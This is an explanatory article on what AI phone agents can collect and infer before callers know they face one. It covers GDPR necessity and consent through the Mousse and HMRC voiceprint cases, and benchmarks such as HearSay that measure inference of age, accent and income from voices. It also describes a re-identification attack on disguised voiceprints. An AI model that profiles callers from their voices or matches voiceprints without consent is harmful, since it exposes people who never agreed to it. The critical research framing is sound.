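# What AI agents may collect and infer before people know they are dealing with one

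## What an AI agent can learn before a person knows it is there

An AI agent is an AI system that perceives its surroundings or data sources and acts on its own towards a goal, such as answering calls or booking appointments. Privacy law and privacy ethics mostly assume that people know when somebody is collecting information about them and can agree, refuse or walk away. A person who meets an AI agent may not have that knowledge or choice at first. They may mistake the voice on a phone call for a human receptionist, overlook a device that is listening, or reply to a forum post without knowing that software wrote it. What the agent may collect and infer before the person finds out is partly a legal question, discussed mostly in terms taken from the European Union's data protection rules, and partly an ethical one.

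### One call, second by second

Suppose a woman phones a dental practice to move her son's check-up, and an AI agent answers. The timings in this example are only a rough guide, since systems differ in speed and in how much data they keep.

| Second | What happens | What the system could hold by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The line connects | Her number and the time of the call; after a lookup in the practice's records, her name, her address and her children's appointments |
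| 1 | Sound arrives before anyone speaks | Background noise: a television, her son coughing, her husband asking whom she is ringing |
| 3 | The agent greets her in a voice that passes for human | How long she takes to reply |
| 6 | She explains that Tom has a temperature and cannot come on Thursday | A transcript with a child's name and a fact about his health; the sound of her voice, and any estimate of her age or mood that a model draws from it |
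| 20 | An oddly repeated phrase gives the agent away | Everything above |
| 25 | She goes on, because she still needs a new appointment | Everything above, and it would be the same if she hung up |

The right-hand column lists what the system could hold, depending on how the practice and its supplier set it up. They could delete the audio once it is transcribed, and they could delay the lookup until she gives a name. But on the settings that collect more, the system has most of the list by second 6, and her first decision about the AI comes at second 25. Hanging up then would stop further collection, but it would not delete her number, the transcript or the recording, and she would have no appointment.

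Answering machines have recorded callers for decades, but an agent can also act between the recording and the reply. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes an agent built on a large language model as a model in a loop: it chooses a step towards its goal, takes it, checks the result and repeats until the task is finished. Many of these steps are tool calls, which are requests to another program, for instance to read a calendar or search a database. With an ordinary chatbot, an operator could protect privacy at one point, the final answer. An agent's data also pass through its queries, the records it retrieves and the notes it writes to memory, none of which the user sees. In the dental call, the woman hears the greeting but not the lookup that came before it.

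The lookup can also go beyond the practice's own files. Webber, an in-house lawyer, writes in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* that agents routinely combine customer records, transaction logs, session history, directory data and feeds bought from third parties.

### Data, awareness and the people involved

The woman hands over some of the data in the call. She gives her son's name, for example, because she wants the practice to have it. Observed data are those a system records without the person handing them over, such as the sound of a voice or the timing of clicks. Inferred data are conclusions a system draws about a person, correct or not. If a model concludes that the caller is fifty and anxious when she is thirty-four with a cold, the practice still holds that statement about her and may act on it.

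Observed data easily lead to inferences about a person. Berrick (2025), in *Minding Mindful Machines*, gives the example of an agent that takes screenshots of a browser window to fill a shopping cart. The screenshots show more than the task needs, enough for someone to infer intimate details of the shopper's life.

Knowing engagement begins when a person knows that they are dealing with an AI, who runs it, and what it collects or infers, and has chosen to continue. This is a working definition with no legal standing. The caller has not reached this state at second 20, and at second 25 she has only partly reached it. She knows that she is talking to software and can assume that the practice runs it, but she doesn't know whether it is estimating her mood.

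Cases like this involve three kinds of people. Users know they are using the agent, like the receptionist who reads its call notes or a patient who chooses the automated line. Unaware callers and readers deal with the agent directly but think it is a person. Bystanders do not deal with the agent, but it receives their data because they are in the room, in a photograph or mentioned in someone else's inbox. The woman starts as an unaware caller and comes close to being a user by the end of the call. Her husband is a bystander throughout and will not hear an announcement played in her ear. Tom is also a bystander, but the call is about his health, so he is probably the most exposed person in it.

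### The European rules in brief

The legal terms come from the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing is any operation on such data, including collecting them, recording them, and drawing inferences from them. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how the processing happens and is legally responsible for it. In the dental call, the controller is the dental practice. The agent cannot be a controller, but its supplier could become one by using the recordings for its own purposes.

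Under Article 6 a controller needs at least one of six legal bases:

- The person has consented to the processing for one or more specific purposes.
- The processing is necessary to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps that they asked for before entering one.
- The processing is necessary for the controller to meet a legal obligation.
- The processing is necessary to protect the vital interests of the person or of somebody else.
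- The processing is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority.
- The processing is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests or rights override them.

Article 9 is stricter about special category data, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Controllers may not process these unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care by a professional with a duty of secrecy. *CHAPTER II*, a reprint by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, contains the full wording of both articles. It matters for agents that Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions, not only what people state outright. Biometric data fall under it only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, so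 the same voice recording can be ordinary personal data in one system and special category data in another.

Parts of this may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and the final negotiations cannot start until it does.

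### What "necessary" means: the Mousse ruling

Five of the six legal bases contain the word "necessary". So does the principle of data minimisation in Article 5(1)(c), which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The clearest recent explanation of that word comes from a dispute about train tickets that did not involve AI.

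SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, made every customer tick "Monsieur" or "Madame" before buying. Mousse, a French association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL closed the complaint in March 2021, reasoning that the title was necessary for the contract because addressing customers by title matched accepted usage. Mousse took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court ruled on 9 January 2025 in *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (2025).

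The Court started from the general rule that processing is not necessary if the controller could reasonably achieve the same objective just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights. The controller has more to prove when it relies on a contract as its legal basis. The processing must be "objectively indispensable" (in the English of the CJEU's press release on the case, *GDPR and rail transport*, 2025), and the controller has to show why the main object of the contract would fail without it. It does not help that the contract mentions the processing or that it is useful.

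SNCF Connect's contract with its customers is for transport. That involves writing to them, to send a ticket or warn of a change, and a company may reasonably want to be polite when it writes. But it can be polite without knowing the customer's gender, by using a generic greeting. The judges also noted, subject to checks by the French court, that SNCF Connect seemed to use such greetings already and that a customer who ticked the wrong box would get the same journey. An agent's data can be tested the same way. If a wrong value would change nothing in the service, the service probably did not need the value.

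At the hearing, SNCF Connect gave another reason for collecting titles. Some night trains have carriages for passengers of one gender, and staff who assist disabled passengers may need to know a passenger's gender. The Court held that this could justify asking those passengers, but not others, so collecting titles from everyone, including people on daytime trains, was disproportionate.

The CNIL had also pointed out that customers could later object to the use of their title, but the Court refused to count this as evidence that the processing was necessary. Van Quathem and Bertrand (2025), in *CJEU finds customers’ title is not necessary data*, explain that a right to object presupposes lawful processing. This applies fairly directly to phone agents, so an offer at second 25 to delete a recording does not show that the agent needed to start recording at second 1.

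In *Association Mousse*, France's Conseil d’État annulled the CNIL's decision on 31 July 2025 and sent the complaint back to be reconsidered. It accepted that many customers probably expect to see their title, but held that an optional box would serve them just as well.

### Why the wording of the purpose decides so much

Whether data are necessary depends on the purpose, so the wording of the purpose largely decides the answer. A customer's title is unnecessary if the purpose is "sell a train ticket" but necessary if it is "address each customer according to gender". The judges therefore asked whether gendered messages were themselves part of the service that the customer had bought, and found that they were not. Without a check of this kind, data minimisation would limit controllers only to the data needed for whatever purposes they chose to state. Article 5 also requires purposes to be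 specified, explicit and legitimate, which ought to rule out the vaguest wording.

The dental practice faces the same choice. If its purpose is to rearrange appointments, it needs to know who the patient is and which slots are free. It has to receive the caller's voice to take the call, but it does not have to record the voice or estimate anything from it. If its purpose is "to tailor our service to each caller", then age and mood start to look relevant. A third wording, "to spot urgent cases", is more respectable, and signs of pain in a voice might be relevant to it. As in the night trains example, the practice could ask every caller whether the matter is urgent and go further only with those who answer yes.

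Agents are harder to assess than SNCF Connect's form, which had a fixed box that a judge could examine, because an agent can choose its data while it works. Berrick describes a business that asks an agent for a six-month sales forecast. The agent may decide to use two years of past figures, find errors in them, and turn to other documents that nobody listed beforehand. Webber recommends that controllers assess every field and feed an agent can reach before they deploy it. A procurement agent, for example, may need a supplier's risk score but not the whole litigation file. That seems right but incomplete, because an agent with modest access can still draw conclusions that no field contains.

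### Judging by the setting: contextual integrity

The rules so far assume a controller that states a purpose, and often a person who can agree or object. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account, contextual integrity, instead treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not secrecy alone. As Lahjouji and Colaco summarise it, the same disclosure can be acceptable in one setting and wrong in another, because each setting has its own norms about who may pass what to whom.

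A mother who tells a dental receptionist that her son has a fever relies on norms they both know. If the practice tells an advertiser about the fever, it breaks those norms, and a line in its terms and conditions would not obviously make that acceptable. Judging data collection by such norms is most useful where consent is weakest, as it is in the first twenty seconds of the call and for the husband, whom nobody will ever ask. In both cases, one can ask what a human receptionist would have noticed and recorded. She would have noticed a worried voice and a cough, and might have been kinder because of them, but she would not have written down a guess at the caller's age or kept a sample of the husband's speech.

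One difficulty with this is that custom can be a poor guide. SNCF Connect and the French government asked the Court to consider social conventions when it judged necessity, and the Court refused because the text did not provide for them. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms but allows that presumption to be overridden, so she would not have to side with the railway. Still, a company that wants to keep collecting data it has long collected will find this easier to justify in her terms than in the Court's.

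The other difficulty is specific to machines. The norms for receptionists developed around people, who hear a lot and forget most of it. An agent can keep all of it. The theory leaves open whether the norms allow any listener to hear these things, or only one who will soon forget them.

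## What a model can infer from a voice: the HearSay benchmark

By second 6 of the dental call, the practice's system can have audio of the mother's voice as well as her words. Researchers have measured what AI models can infer from a voice, and the results vary widely by trait.

### What sound adds to words

The size of the vocal folds largely sets the pitch of a voice. The shape of the throat and mouth gives it its timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different on the same note. Pace, pauses and accent come from habit, health, mood and upbringing. The microphone also picks up background sounds in the room, such as a television or a child's cough.

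Many phone systems drop most of this early. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text and a language model reads only the text, so it receives "he can't come on Thursday" without the tremor or the cough. Newer models take in the audio itself. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou et al., 2026) describes their three parts: an encoder that turns the sound wave into numbers, a projector that translates those numbers into the form the language model works with, and the language model.

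The encoder cuts a recording into short overlapping slices. A recording of length T, cut into slices of length W that start H apart, gives ⌊(T − W) / H⌋ + 1 slices. With the common settings of 25 milliseconds for W and 10 milliseconds for H, one second of speech gives 98 slices, which the model receives alongside the written question. Some designs compress the slices into a fixed set of sound units and may lose fine detail of tone. Others keep continuous values, which preserve more information about the speaker. In both cases the operator receives the person's voice, whether or not the service needs it.

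### How HearSay works

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, January 2026) tested 13 such models on 22,064 real recordings. It examined whether a model could infer eight attributes from a voice without being trained to do so: age, gender, education, social stratum, income, accent, weight and health status.

Most of the clips come from videos of public lectures. A software agent read each lecturer's official biography and public records and filled in a profile, marking an entry "verified" if it appeared explicitly in the source and "inferred" if the agent deduced it. The researchers discarded all the inferred entries, and human reviewers checked the rest against the source text. Biographies seldom include a salary, so the income labels are presumably the least reliable.

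Weight and health change over time, so the researchers took the data for both from existing collections. The weight labels come from a speech corpus of 345 people with recorded heights and weights. The health clips are 1,452 coughs, laughs, sighs and throat clearings, with no speech.

The prompt told each model that it was a "Forensic Vocal Profiler", that it should ignore what the speaker said, and that it should give its best inference from the sound alone. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then marked the answers. Wang and colleagues report two measures:

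- The inference accuracy rate is the share of all clips on which the model's answer matched the label.
- The answer refusal rate is the share on which the model declined to answer, for instance by replying that it could not determine the speaker's income.

In HearSay, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model's score can be much lower than its accuracy on the questions it answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35% on income but refused 46% of the time, so it was right on about 64% of the income questions it answered.

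### The scores, attribute by attribute

The guessing column below assumes categories of equal size, roughly as Wang and colleagues describe their data, and uses the number of categories in their worked examples. All figures are percentages. Wang and colleagues grouped the models into nine open and four closed.

| Attribute | Guessing | Open models, average | Closed models, average | Best single model | Refusals, open / closed |
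|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50 | 93 | 66 | 96 | 1 / 17 |
| Accent | 14 | 26 | 28 | 54 | 0 / 18 |
| Age | 25 | 31 | 20 | 50 | 1 / 9 |
| Weight | 25 | 25 | 16 | 44 | 11 / 36 |
| Health | 50 | 43 | 40 | 50 | 10 / 11 |
| Income | 33 | 26 | 17 | 61 | 20 / 51 |
| Social stratum | 33 | 27 | 25 | 47 | 5 / 18 |
| Education | 25 | 15 | 11 | 58 | 5 / 29 |

The average open model does far better than guessing on gender, clearly better on accent and slightly better on age. It matches guessing on weight and does worse on the other four attributes. These results are much weaker than the headline claim that inference from audio beats guessing by 46.4%. That figure matches the gap for gender alone, where the best model scores 96.4 and guessing scores 50.

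He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,000 Chinese speakers for *AudioPrivacy* and labelled them with 11 attributes, from age to shoe size. Their measure is useful for comparing attributes. It takes a model's improvement over always naming the most common category and divides it by the largest possible improvement. If F is the model's score and F₀ is the score from always naming the most common category, the gain is 1 − (1 − F) / (1 − F₀). For example, if F₀ is 0.4 and F is 0.7, the gain is 0.5. Applying roughly the same formula to the open models' average accuracy in HearSay gives gains of 0.86 for gender, 0.14 for accent and 0.07 for age, and no gain for the other attributes.

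The best-model column takes the highest of 13 scores for each attribute, so its more alarming figures overstate how well the method works. The marking was also rough. In the worked examples, an estimate of 50 to 60 years counts as correct for both a "senior adult" and one of "the elderly". Qwen-Omni-Turbo got only 5% on age, although it rarely refused to answer. Random answers would have scored five times higher, so it probably answered in a form that the marker could not match to the labels.

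Accent is the most convincing result after gender. The models' explanations for a Slavic, an Arabic and a Japanese accent quote different words, including "snack", "slabs" and "Stella", but all three words come from the same short passage, which researchers often ask people with different accents to read aloud. If these speakers were reading it, the models could not have identified their accents from their choice of words.

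All 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones will probably do better on some attributes. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models in October 2026. Most recognised gender easily but were worse at recognising age, especially in elderly speakers. But Qwen3-Omni did much better on children and elderly people than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Omni.

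### From the voice or from the words?

A speaker's words can reveal personal information regardless of how she sounds, as when a lecturer mentions her doctorate. Deleting the audio early helps a lot if the information comes from the voice, but it protects nobody if the information comes from the words and the operator keeps the transcript. To find the source, Wang and colleagues gave models the transcripts without the audio and asked the same questions. Even the best accuracy was well below the audio scores, and they concluded that the information came from the voice.

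The conclusion is probably right for gender and accent, but this control is weaker than it looks, because the transcript scores also fell well below the guessing rate, which a model with no information should match. This is probably because models refused, or replied that the text did not reveal the answer, and the grader counted these responses as wrong. If so, the control partly measures caution. A better version would force the model to pick a category or exclude refusals from the score. The control doesn't apply to health, since a cough has no transcript.

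*SPARC* (2026) suggests that words do carry some information about these traits. It had models read pairs of transcripts and judge whether the two speakers shared an attribute. It reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts pairs as often as it wrongly rejects them, so 50% is chance. For age group, the best results were around 44%, only slightly better than chance. For accent, GPT-5-mini got between 27% and 35%, depending on whether the speakers were on the same topic. An operator who keeps only transcripts therefore still keeps some information about speakers' accents.

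A different check replaces the recording with silence. DCASE's *Audio-Dependent Question Answering*, a task in a research challenge on sound recognition, cites research in which models scored over 50% on certain audio benchmarks without any audio. The HearSay researchers gave each model empty audio, recorded its default answer, and checked whether real audio changed it. Real audio changed the answers of Qwen3-Omni-Flash and MiniCPM-o-2.6 a lot, but barely changed those of MERaLiON and Kimi-Audio, especially on social attributes such as income.

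Yet MERaLiON has the second-highest income score, 52%. If a model that barely uses the audio can score that high, then more than half of the income clips probably share one label, and one in three is too low a baseline. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's 61%, which Wang and colleagues present as striking, would then be only nine points better than giving the same answer every time.

### Refusals and reasoning

Most of the open models answered nearly every question. The closed models refused more often, though not consistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61% of income questions but under 2% of gender questions, where it was right 94% of the time. GPT-4o-Audio refused every weight question, 94% of income questions and 63% of gender questions.

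OpenAI had described this policy in 2024, in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for GPT-4o. The card separated "ungrounded inference", such as judging intelligence from a voice, from "sensitive trait attribution", such as naming an accent, which a listener could plausibly do. OpenAI trained the model to refuse the ungrounded requests and to hedge its answers about sensitive traits. That hedging may explain GPT-4o-Audio's results on gender in HearSay, where it was right on 4% of the clips and refused 63%, leaving a third marked as errors. Guessing between two answers should produce about as many correct answers as errors, so it is more likely that the model hedged and its hedges were marked as mistakes.

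The line OpenAI drew is sensible and predates the benchmark. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction asking six models to avoid speculative inferences about sensitive attributes, refusals on income rose from 28% to almost 100%, while refusals on gender stayed below 1%. But a refusal only limits what a model tells the person asking. The test doesn't show whether a model that declines to state an income still uses its guess elsewhere in the conversation.

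Asking a model to reason step by step before answering had mixed effects. Qwen3-Omni-Flash gained 22.1 percentage points on accent, 10.8 on income and 7.0 on education, while Kimi-Audio lost 13.7 on income and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 23.5 on weight. These losses seem inconsistent with the main results, where Kimi-Audio's 2% on income and Qwen2.5-Omni's 19% on weight were too low to fall that far. The numbers would fit if the main results already included the reasoning step. In that case, reasoning raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accent score from about 6%, which is worse than guessing, to 28%, which is twice as good as guessing.

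Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The Man Behind the Sound*, that models mostly did worse when they had to explain their reasoning. Qwen2-Audio correctly identified a Scottish accent, then called the same speaker American when asked for its reasoning. The evidence here that smarter models will profile better comes from one model, though the forecast seems fair.

### An agent that cross-examines a recording

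A phone agent can check its guesses about a speaker and combine results from several clips. *The Man Behind the Sound* describes an agent called Gifts, which pairs a language model with an audio model. The language model uses a description and transcript of each clip to tell the audio model what to focus on. After the audio model makes a guess, the language model gives it short questions about clues that would support the guess, which it can answer only with true, false or uncertain. If the answers don't support the guess, the audio model has to guess again. Finally, the language model merges the results from all the clips of one person.

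Gifts averaged 87 out of 100 across 12 attributes. The best audio model working alone averaged 77, and the best language model given only descriptions and transcripts averaged 70. In a separate comparison, 50 people profiled three individuals and could use search engines and chatbots. They averaged 67 and took about 35 minutes, while Gifts averaged 90 and took eight minutes.

These scores are for fictional people. To build the main dataset, the researchers took voices from a public collection, randomly assigned them attributes such as occupation, and added sounds that three experts had picked as typical of each attribute. The other dataset consists of 40 characters from American television dramas. A high score on income therefore means that the agent links the same sounds with money as the experts did, or as a casting director would, since the benchmark uses nobody's actual income. The scoring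 also gives partial credit, which makes it hard to work out what score guessing would produce.

In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro inferred from a clip of people talking at a dining table, with dishes clinking, that the person was "Middle Class or higher" and had a circle of close, like-minded friends. The sound of dishes is weak evidence of class, since most people own them.

### Rare but certain matches

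All the results so far are averages, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) show this for identity. They ran recordings through software meant to disguise the speaker, then tested whether an attacker could still tell that two clips came from the same person. An operator that verifies callers by voiceprint, a numerical template of the voice, does the same kind of matching with the caller's real voice.

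The attacker compared each new clip with 30 clips of each known speaker, either by measuring its similarity to their average or by using only the closest single match. The equal error rates were almost the same, 36.3% and 35.1%, and either would suggest a poor attack. Tsaprazlis and colleagues then set the threshold so strictly that the attacker would wrongly match only one in 10,000 pairs of different speakers. At that threshold, the averaging attacker found 0.18% of the true matches and the closest-match attacker found 18.8%, about a hundred times as many. With 200 clips per speaker, the closest-match attacker found more than half.

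The disguise still worked for most speakers, but the attacker could be almost certain for nearly one in five of the true pairs. Inferences about attributes could be just as uneven. A model that is right about age 31% of the time might be poor on most voices and very reliable on a few, or mediocre on all of them, and HearSay's averages don't show which. Simple classifiers trained on the disguised speech recovered gender and accent almost perfectly, so the disguise did little to hide those attributes.

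### Profiles made of wrong guesses

A profile inferred from someone's voice may lead back to them even if it contains mistakes. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) tested this in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, using 72 celebrities with known gender, age group, accent and profession. Their classifiers were nearly perfect on gender. On a speaker's full set of recordings, they reached 83% for age, 75% for accent and 60% for profession. A baseline that guesses in proportion to how common each category is reached 71%, 39% and 42%.

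With the true attributes, 38.9% of the speakers had a profile that no other speaker shared. With the inferred attributes, 31.9% did, so the errors protected speakers a little. But the errors also moved people out of the larger matching groups, where they were hardest to identify, and the share of speakers in groups of fewer than ten rose from 72.2% to 80.6%.

The researchers then tried to identify each speaker from one utterance by comparing its inferred profile with stored profiles. The attack succeeded 28% of the time when the stored profiles held the true attributes, and 33% when they held attributes inferred by the same classifiers. Picking the same category for everybody would have succeeded in 1 case in 72. The inferred attributes worked better because a classifier tends to make the same mistake about the same voice. For example, if it always classifies a certain Dutch actor as a German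 politician, that label still helps match a new recording to his stored profile.

Seventy-two people is a small group. Two genders, three age groups, 29 accents and six professions make 1,044 possible profiles, so in a city of a million each profile would fit nearly a thousand people on average, though rare ones would fit far fewer. The danger is greatest when the caller must be someone on a short list, such as the patients of one dental practice.

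### Health, income and character

Whether a voice reveals someone's health, income or character depends on how that trait is connected to the sound. Sex and age change the body that makes the sound, and an accent is part of the sound. Body size has a plausible link too. A study by He and colleagues reports a high risk of leakage for more than half of the 11 attributes it covers, and leakage even from non-vocal sounds such as footsteps.

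Health belongs partly in this group, because an illness that affects the muscles of speech can be audible. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Qwen2-Audio scored 49% on recordings of patients with six diseases, including movement disorders, where guessing would score 11%. No model did better than chance on HearSay's coughs and sighs. In one of the few explanations shown, a model judged a speaker ill because of a deep, low sigh. On this evidence, a model might notice a neurological disease in a caller's speech, but it could not tell much from Tom's cough.

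No physical feature of the voice directly indicates income, and the models' explanations show which cues they use instead. One speaker was judged poor because of a rough, breathy voice and "somewhat unpolished delivery". Another was placed in a lower social stratum because of "a noticeable accent", and a third was judged to have left education after high school because he sounded young. All three answers matched their labels. The education answer at least relies on the speaker's age, which is audible. The other two rely on stereotypes that happened to be correct, and the first would also label a rich man with a sore throat as poor.

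The evidence that models can infer personality from a voice is even weaker. Qwen2-Audio scored 90% on "personality" in *The Man Behind the Sound*, but the test used recordings of 24 people expressing eight emotions, and an emotion performed for a recording is not a personality trait. Inferring callers' moods, as one Hungarian bank did, raises separate problems.

A wrong inference can do as much damage as a right one, because the operator acts on it either way and the caller can't correct a guess she doesn't know about. To study what happens after an inference, Ambilduke and colleagues had models choose between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped continuations of what a speaker had said, without asking them to consider age or gender. The models stereotyped women and elderly people. They still did so when a transcript replaced the speech, so much of the stereotyping comes from the underlying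 language model. It got worse when the researchers stated the speaker's age or gender in text.

If the dental practice's agent writes "female, elderly, anxious" in the mother's record after one call, every later model that reads the record gets an explicit label, the condition that made stereotyping worse. She is thirty-four and had a cold, and several of these models got age wrong most often for elderly speakers. Later models would not have her real age unless somebody asked her for it.

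## Consent on a tax helpline: HMRC's voiceprints

Between January 2017 and October 2018, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, made voiceprints of about seven million people who rang its helplines. Its system was a phone menu with speech recognition, much simpler than an AI agent. Callers knew they were talking to a machine and who ran it, and they heard a description of the voiceprint before giving one. The regulator still found that HMRC did not have valid consent. An AI agent that asks for permission by phone could fail in the same ways.

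### What callers heard

HMRC meant its Voice ID scheme to replace security questions. HMRC's *Privacy impact assessment Voice Biometrics* (2017) describes the order of the call. Callers gave their reason for ringing and their National Insurance number, which identifies people for tax and benefits, and answered the security questions. Then, before they joined the queue for an adviser, the system asked them to say "my voice is my password". It asked up to five times because it needed three usable recordings to make a voiceprint from more than 100 characteristics, such as pitch and accent.

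The campaign group Big Brother Watch rang HMRC's self-assessment line and published a transcript in *5 million biometric IDs by the back door* (2018). Callers were told that Voice ID was quicker and more secure than security questions, that it turned the sound of their voice into a pattern as unique as a fingerprint, and that it worked even if they had a cold. They were then told to say a phrase. They were not told that they could refuse, what would happen if they did, how long HMRC would keep the voiceprint, or how to get it deleted.

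Callers could decline a Voice ID, but the system treated a refusal as a technical fault. When it asked a caller from Big Brother Watch to repeat a phrase, the caller answered "no", and the system replied that it was important to repeat the phrase exactly. After the third "no", it apologised for failing to create a Voice ID, suggested background noise or a bad connection as the cause, and said it would try again on a later call.

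HMRC promised an opt-out in its impact assessment, and in practice callers could leave the scheme by telling an adviser, but this helped only those who already knew it was optional. The assessment is dated 23 March 2017, two months after the launch, and its table for approving the risks is blank. HMRC also wrote in it that the system had "no delete function" and that its supplier would hold the data for a number of years.

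### From the complaint to the deletion

In June 2018, Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. By then HMRC had told the group that it held 5.1 million voiceprints, collected on the basis of "implied consent" (Trendall, 2018, *HMRC used ‘implied consent’ to collect voiceprints of five million citizens*).

That September Jon Thompson, the head of HMRC, defended this position before a House of Commons committee, arguing that the message was clear enough for permission to be "implicit". Lee Rowley, an MP, read the script aloud and asked where it told callers that they did not have to say the phrase. Thompson conceded that it did not, but said HMRC had already changed the message so that callers could either repeat the phrase or say "no" and move on. In a later letter he said HMRC made the changes in October 2018, a month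 after the hearing.

By 15 December 2018, according to HMRC (2019), 6,959,670 people were enrolled and 162,185 had opted out, about 2% of the total. Another 87 had asked directly for deletion. *The ICO takes Enforcement Action against HMRC* (2019), a summary by the law firm DWF, reports that when HMRC asked the people whose voiceprints it held for consent, about 1.25 million replied and about 20% of them, roughly 250,000, refused. People who object are probably more likely to reply, so 20% may overstate the share of all callers who objected. Still, more people refused when HMRC asked them directly than had opted out in nearly two years, when callers had to find the opt-out themselves.

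The ICO's enforcement notice of 9 May 2019 gave HMRC 28 days to delete every voiceprint for which it lacked explicit consent, and to make its suppliers do the same, or risk a fine. In *Using biometric data in a fair, transparent and accountable manner* (2019), the ICO's deputy commissioner, Steve Wood, explained that callers had no clear way to decline and that HMRC had not properly assessed the risks before the launch.

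HMRC had started deleting records by then. Thompson (2019), in *HMRC's Voice ID system and GDPR*, put the number to be deleted at about five million. HMRC kept about 1.5 million, belonging to people who had used the service since the October changes.

### What valid consent takes

The GDPR applied in the UK from 25 May 2018, including to voiceprints HMRC had already taken, because storing personal data counts as processing. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the controller must be able to prove the consent, and the person must be able to withdraw it.

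Consent is not freely given if the person would lose something important by refusing. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, cast doubt on consent given to public authorities, because people usually have no realistic alternative to dealing with them. But the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of EU data protection authorities, does not rule it out. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) give the example of a town that offers email updates about road works. Residents who decline lose nothing important and can read the same news on the town's website.

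HMRC could have met this standard. Mel Stride, a Treasury minister, told Parliament that voice was one of three ways to verify a caller and that customers could choose whether to use it. *Revenue and Customs* (Stride, 2019) gives this choice as the reason HMRC relied on consent and not on "public task", its legal basis for most other processing. A caller who refused would lose only a shortcut. But according to Birketts, another law firm, the ICO criticised HMRC for not telling callers that refusing would do them no harm, and gave weight to the position of people who depended on HMRC for benefits. Someone who calls about the tax credits that pay their rent is unlikely to test whether an instruction is optional.

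Consent must also be specific to a purpose. Callers heard about one purpose, skipping the security questions, but HMRC's impact assessment also listed deterring fraudsters, cutting costs and possibly using Voice ID in its digital services. A caller would probably expect HMRC to recognise her on a different tax line, but might not expect it to use her voice in an investigation. The 2025 version of HMRC's *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* (2018) is clearer, but it still promises to use the voiceprint "only" to identify the caller. It then describes using the voiceprint in fraud investigations, with public task as the legal basis, and comparing callers with a generic voice model built from customers' data.

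For consent to be informed, people need to know at least who the controller is and what the data are for, and they must be told of their right to withdraw before they agree. HMRC's callers knew who was asking and were told one purpose, but they were not told they could withdraw. HMRC did not publish its privacy notice for the scheme until July 2018, eighteen months after the launch. A long notice is impractical on a phone call, so the spoken request has to include the essentials.

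In October 2019, a few months after the HMRC notice, the Court of Justice clarified when consent is unambiguous. The case concerned Planet49, a company whose online lottery page had a box already ticked to allow advertising cookies. According to National Law Review's *EDPB issues updated consent guidelines while German Federal Supreme Court follows*, the court ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A user who leaves the tick in place may never have noticed the box.

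Consent requires an action that shows agreement to the processing. HMRC's callers did act, unlike someone who leaves a pre-ticked box unchanged, because they said "my voice is my password" aloud. But a caller who liked the idea of a voiceprint and a caller who thought it was compulsory would both have said it, so HMRC could not tell from the phrase which of them had agreed.

Orange, a telecoms company, kept copies of customers' identity documents and relied on contracts with a box, ticked by its sales staff, stating that the customer had agreed. Customers who refused had to confirm their refusal in writing. In *Orange Romania* (2020), the Court held that Orange had to prove that each customer had actively agreed after receiving clear information. A signed contract did not prove this if the company had ticked the box beforehand. Requiring extra paperwork from people who refused could also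 mean that they did not have a free choice. HMRC could prove that its callers had spoken the phrase, but its own script was evidence that they had not learned they could refuse. Having to say "no" three times, and again on the next call, is a burden much like Orange's extra form.

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, as the law firm Doyle Clayton points out in *ICO orders HMRC to delete 5 million biometric records*. Enrolling took about a minute. When Big Brother Watch's caller asked to have a voiceprint removed, the caller spent 15 minutes reaching an adviser and another 10 on hold before the adviser turned Voice ID off for that account. The adviser did not know whether this deleted the voiceprint, and after more than 35 minutes recommended a subject access request, which gives people a copy of their data but does not delete it.

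Voiceprints also fall under Article 9, and the ICO considered explicit consent the only exception HMRC could have relied on. Explicit consent means that the person expressly states their agreement, so "implied consent" could not have been enough even if HMRC had met every other requirement. Some places, including Illinois, have separate laws on voiceprints.

People can give explicit consent by phone. HMRC advisers must get a customer's spoken consent before discussing their affairs with a friend or relative. They must record that consent for each call and never assume it from an earlier one.

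HMRC began extending a redesigned Voice ID across its helplines in July 2025. According to HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025), an adviser offers Voice ID, and callers who accept create a voiceprint at the end of the call. Those who decline keep using the security questions. HMRC asks for consent again every three years and deletes the voiceprint overnight if the caller withdraws consent. Moving enrolment to the end of the call is probably the most useful change, because callers who have already been helped lose little by refusing.

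### Asking by voice means listening first

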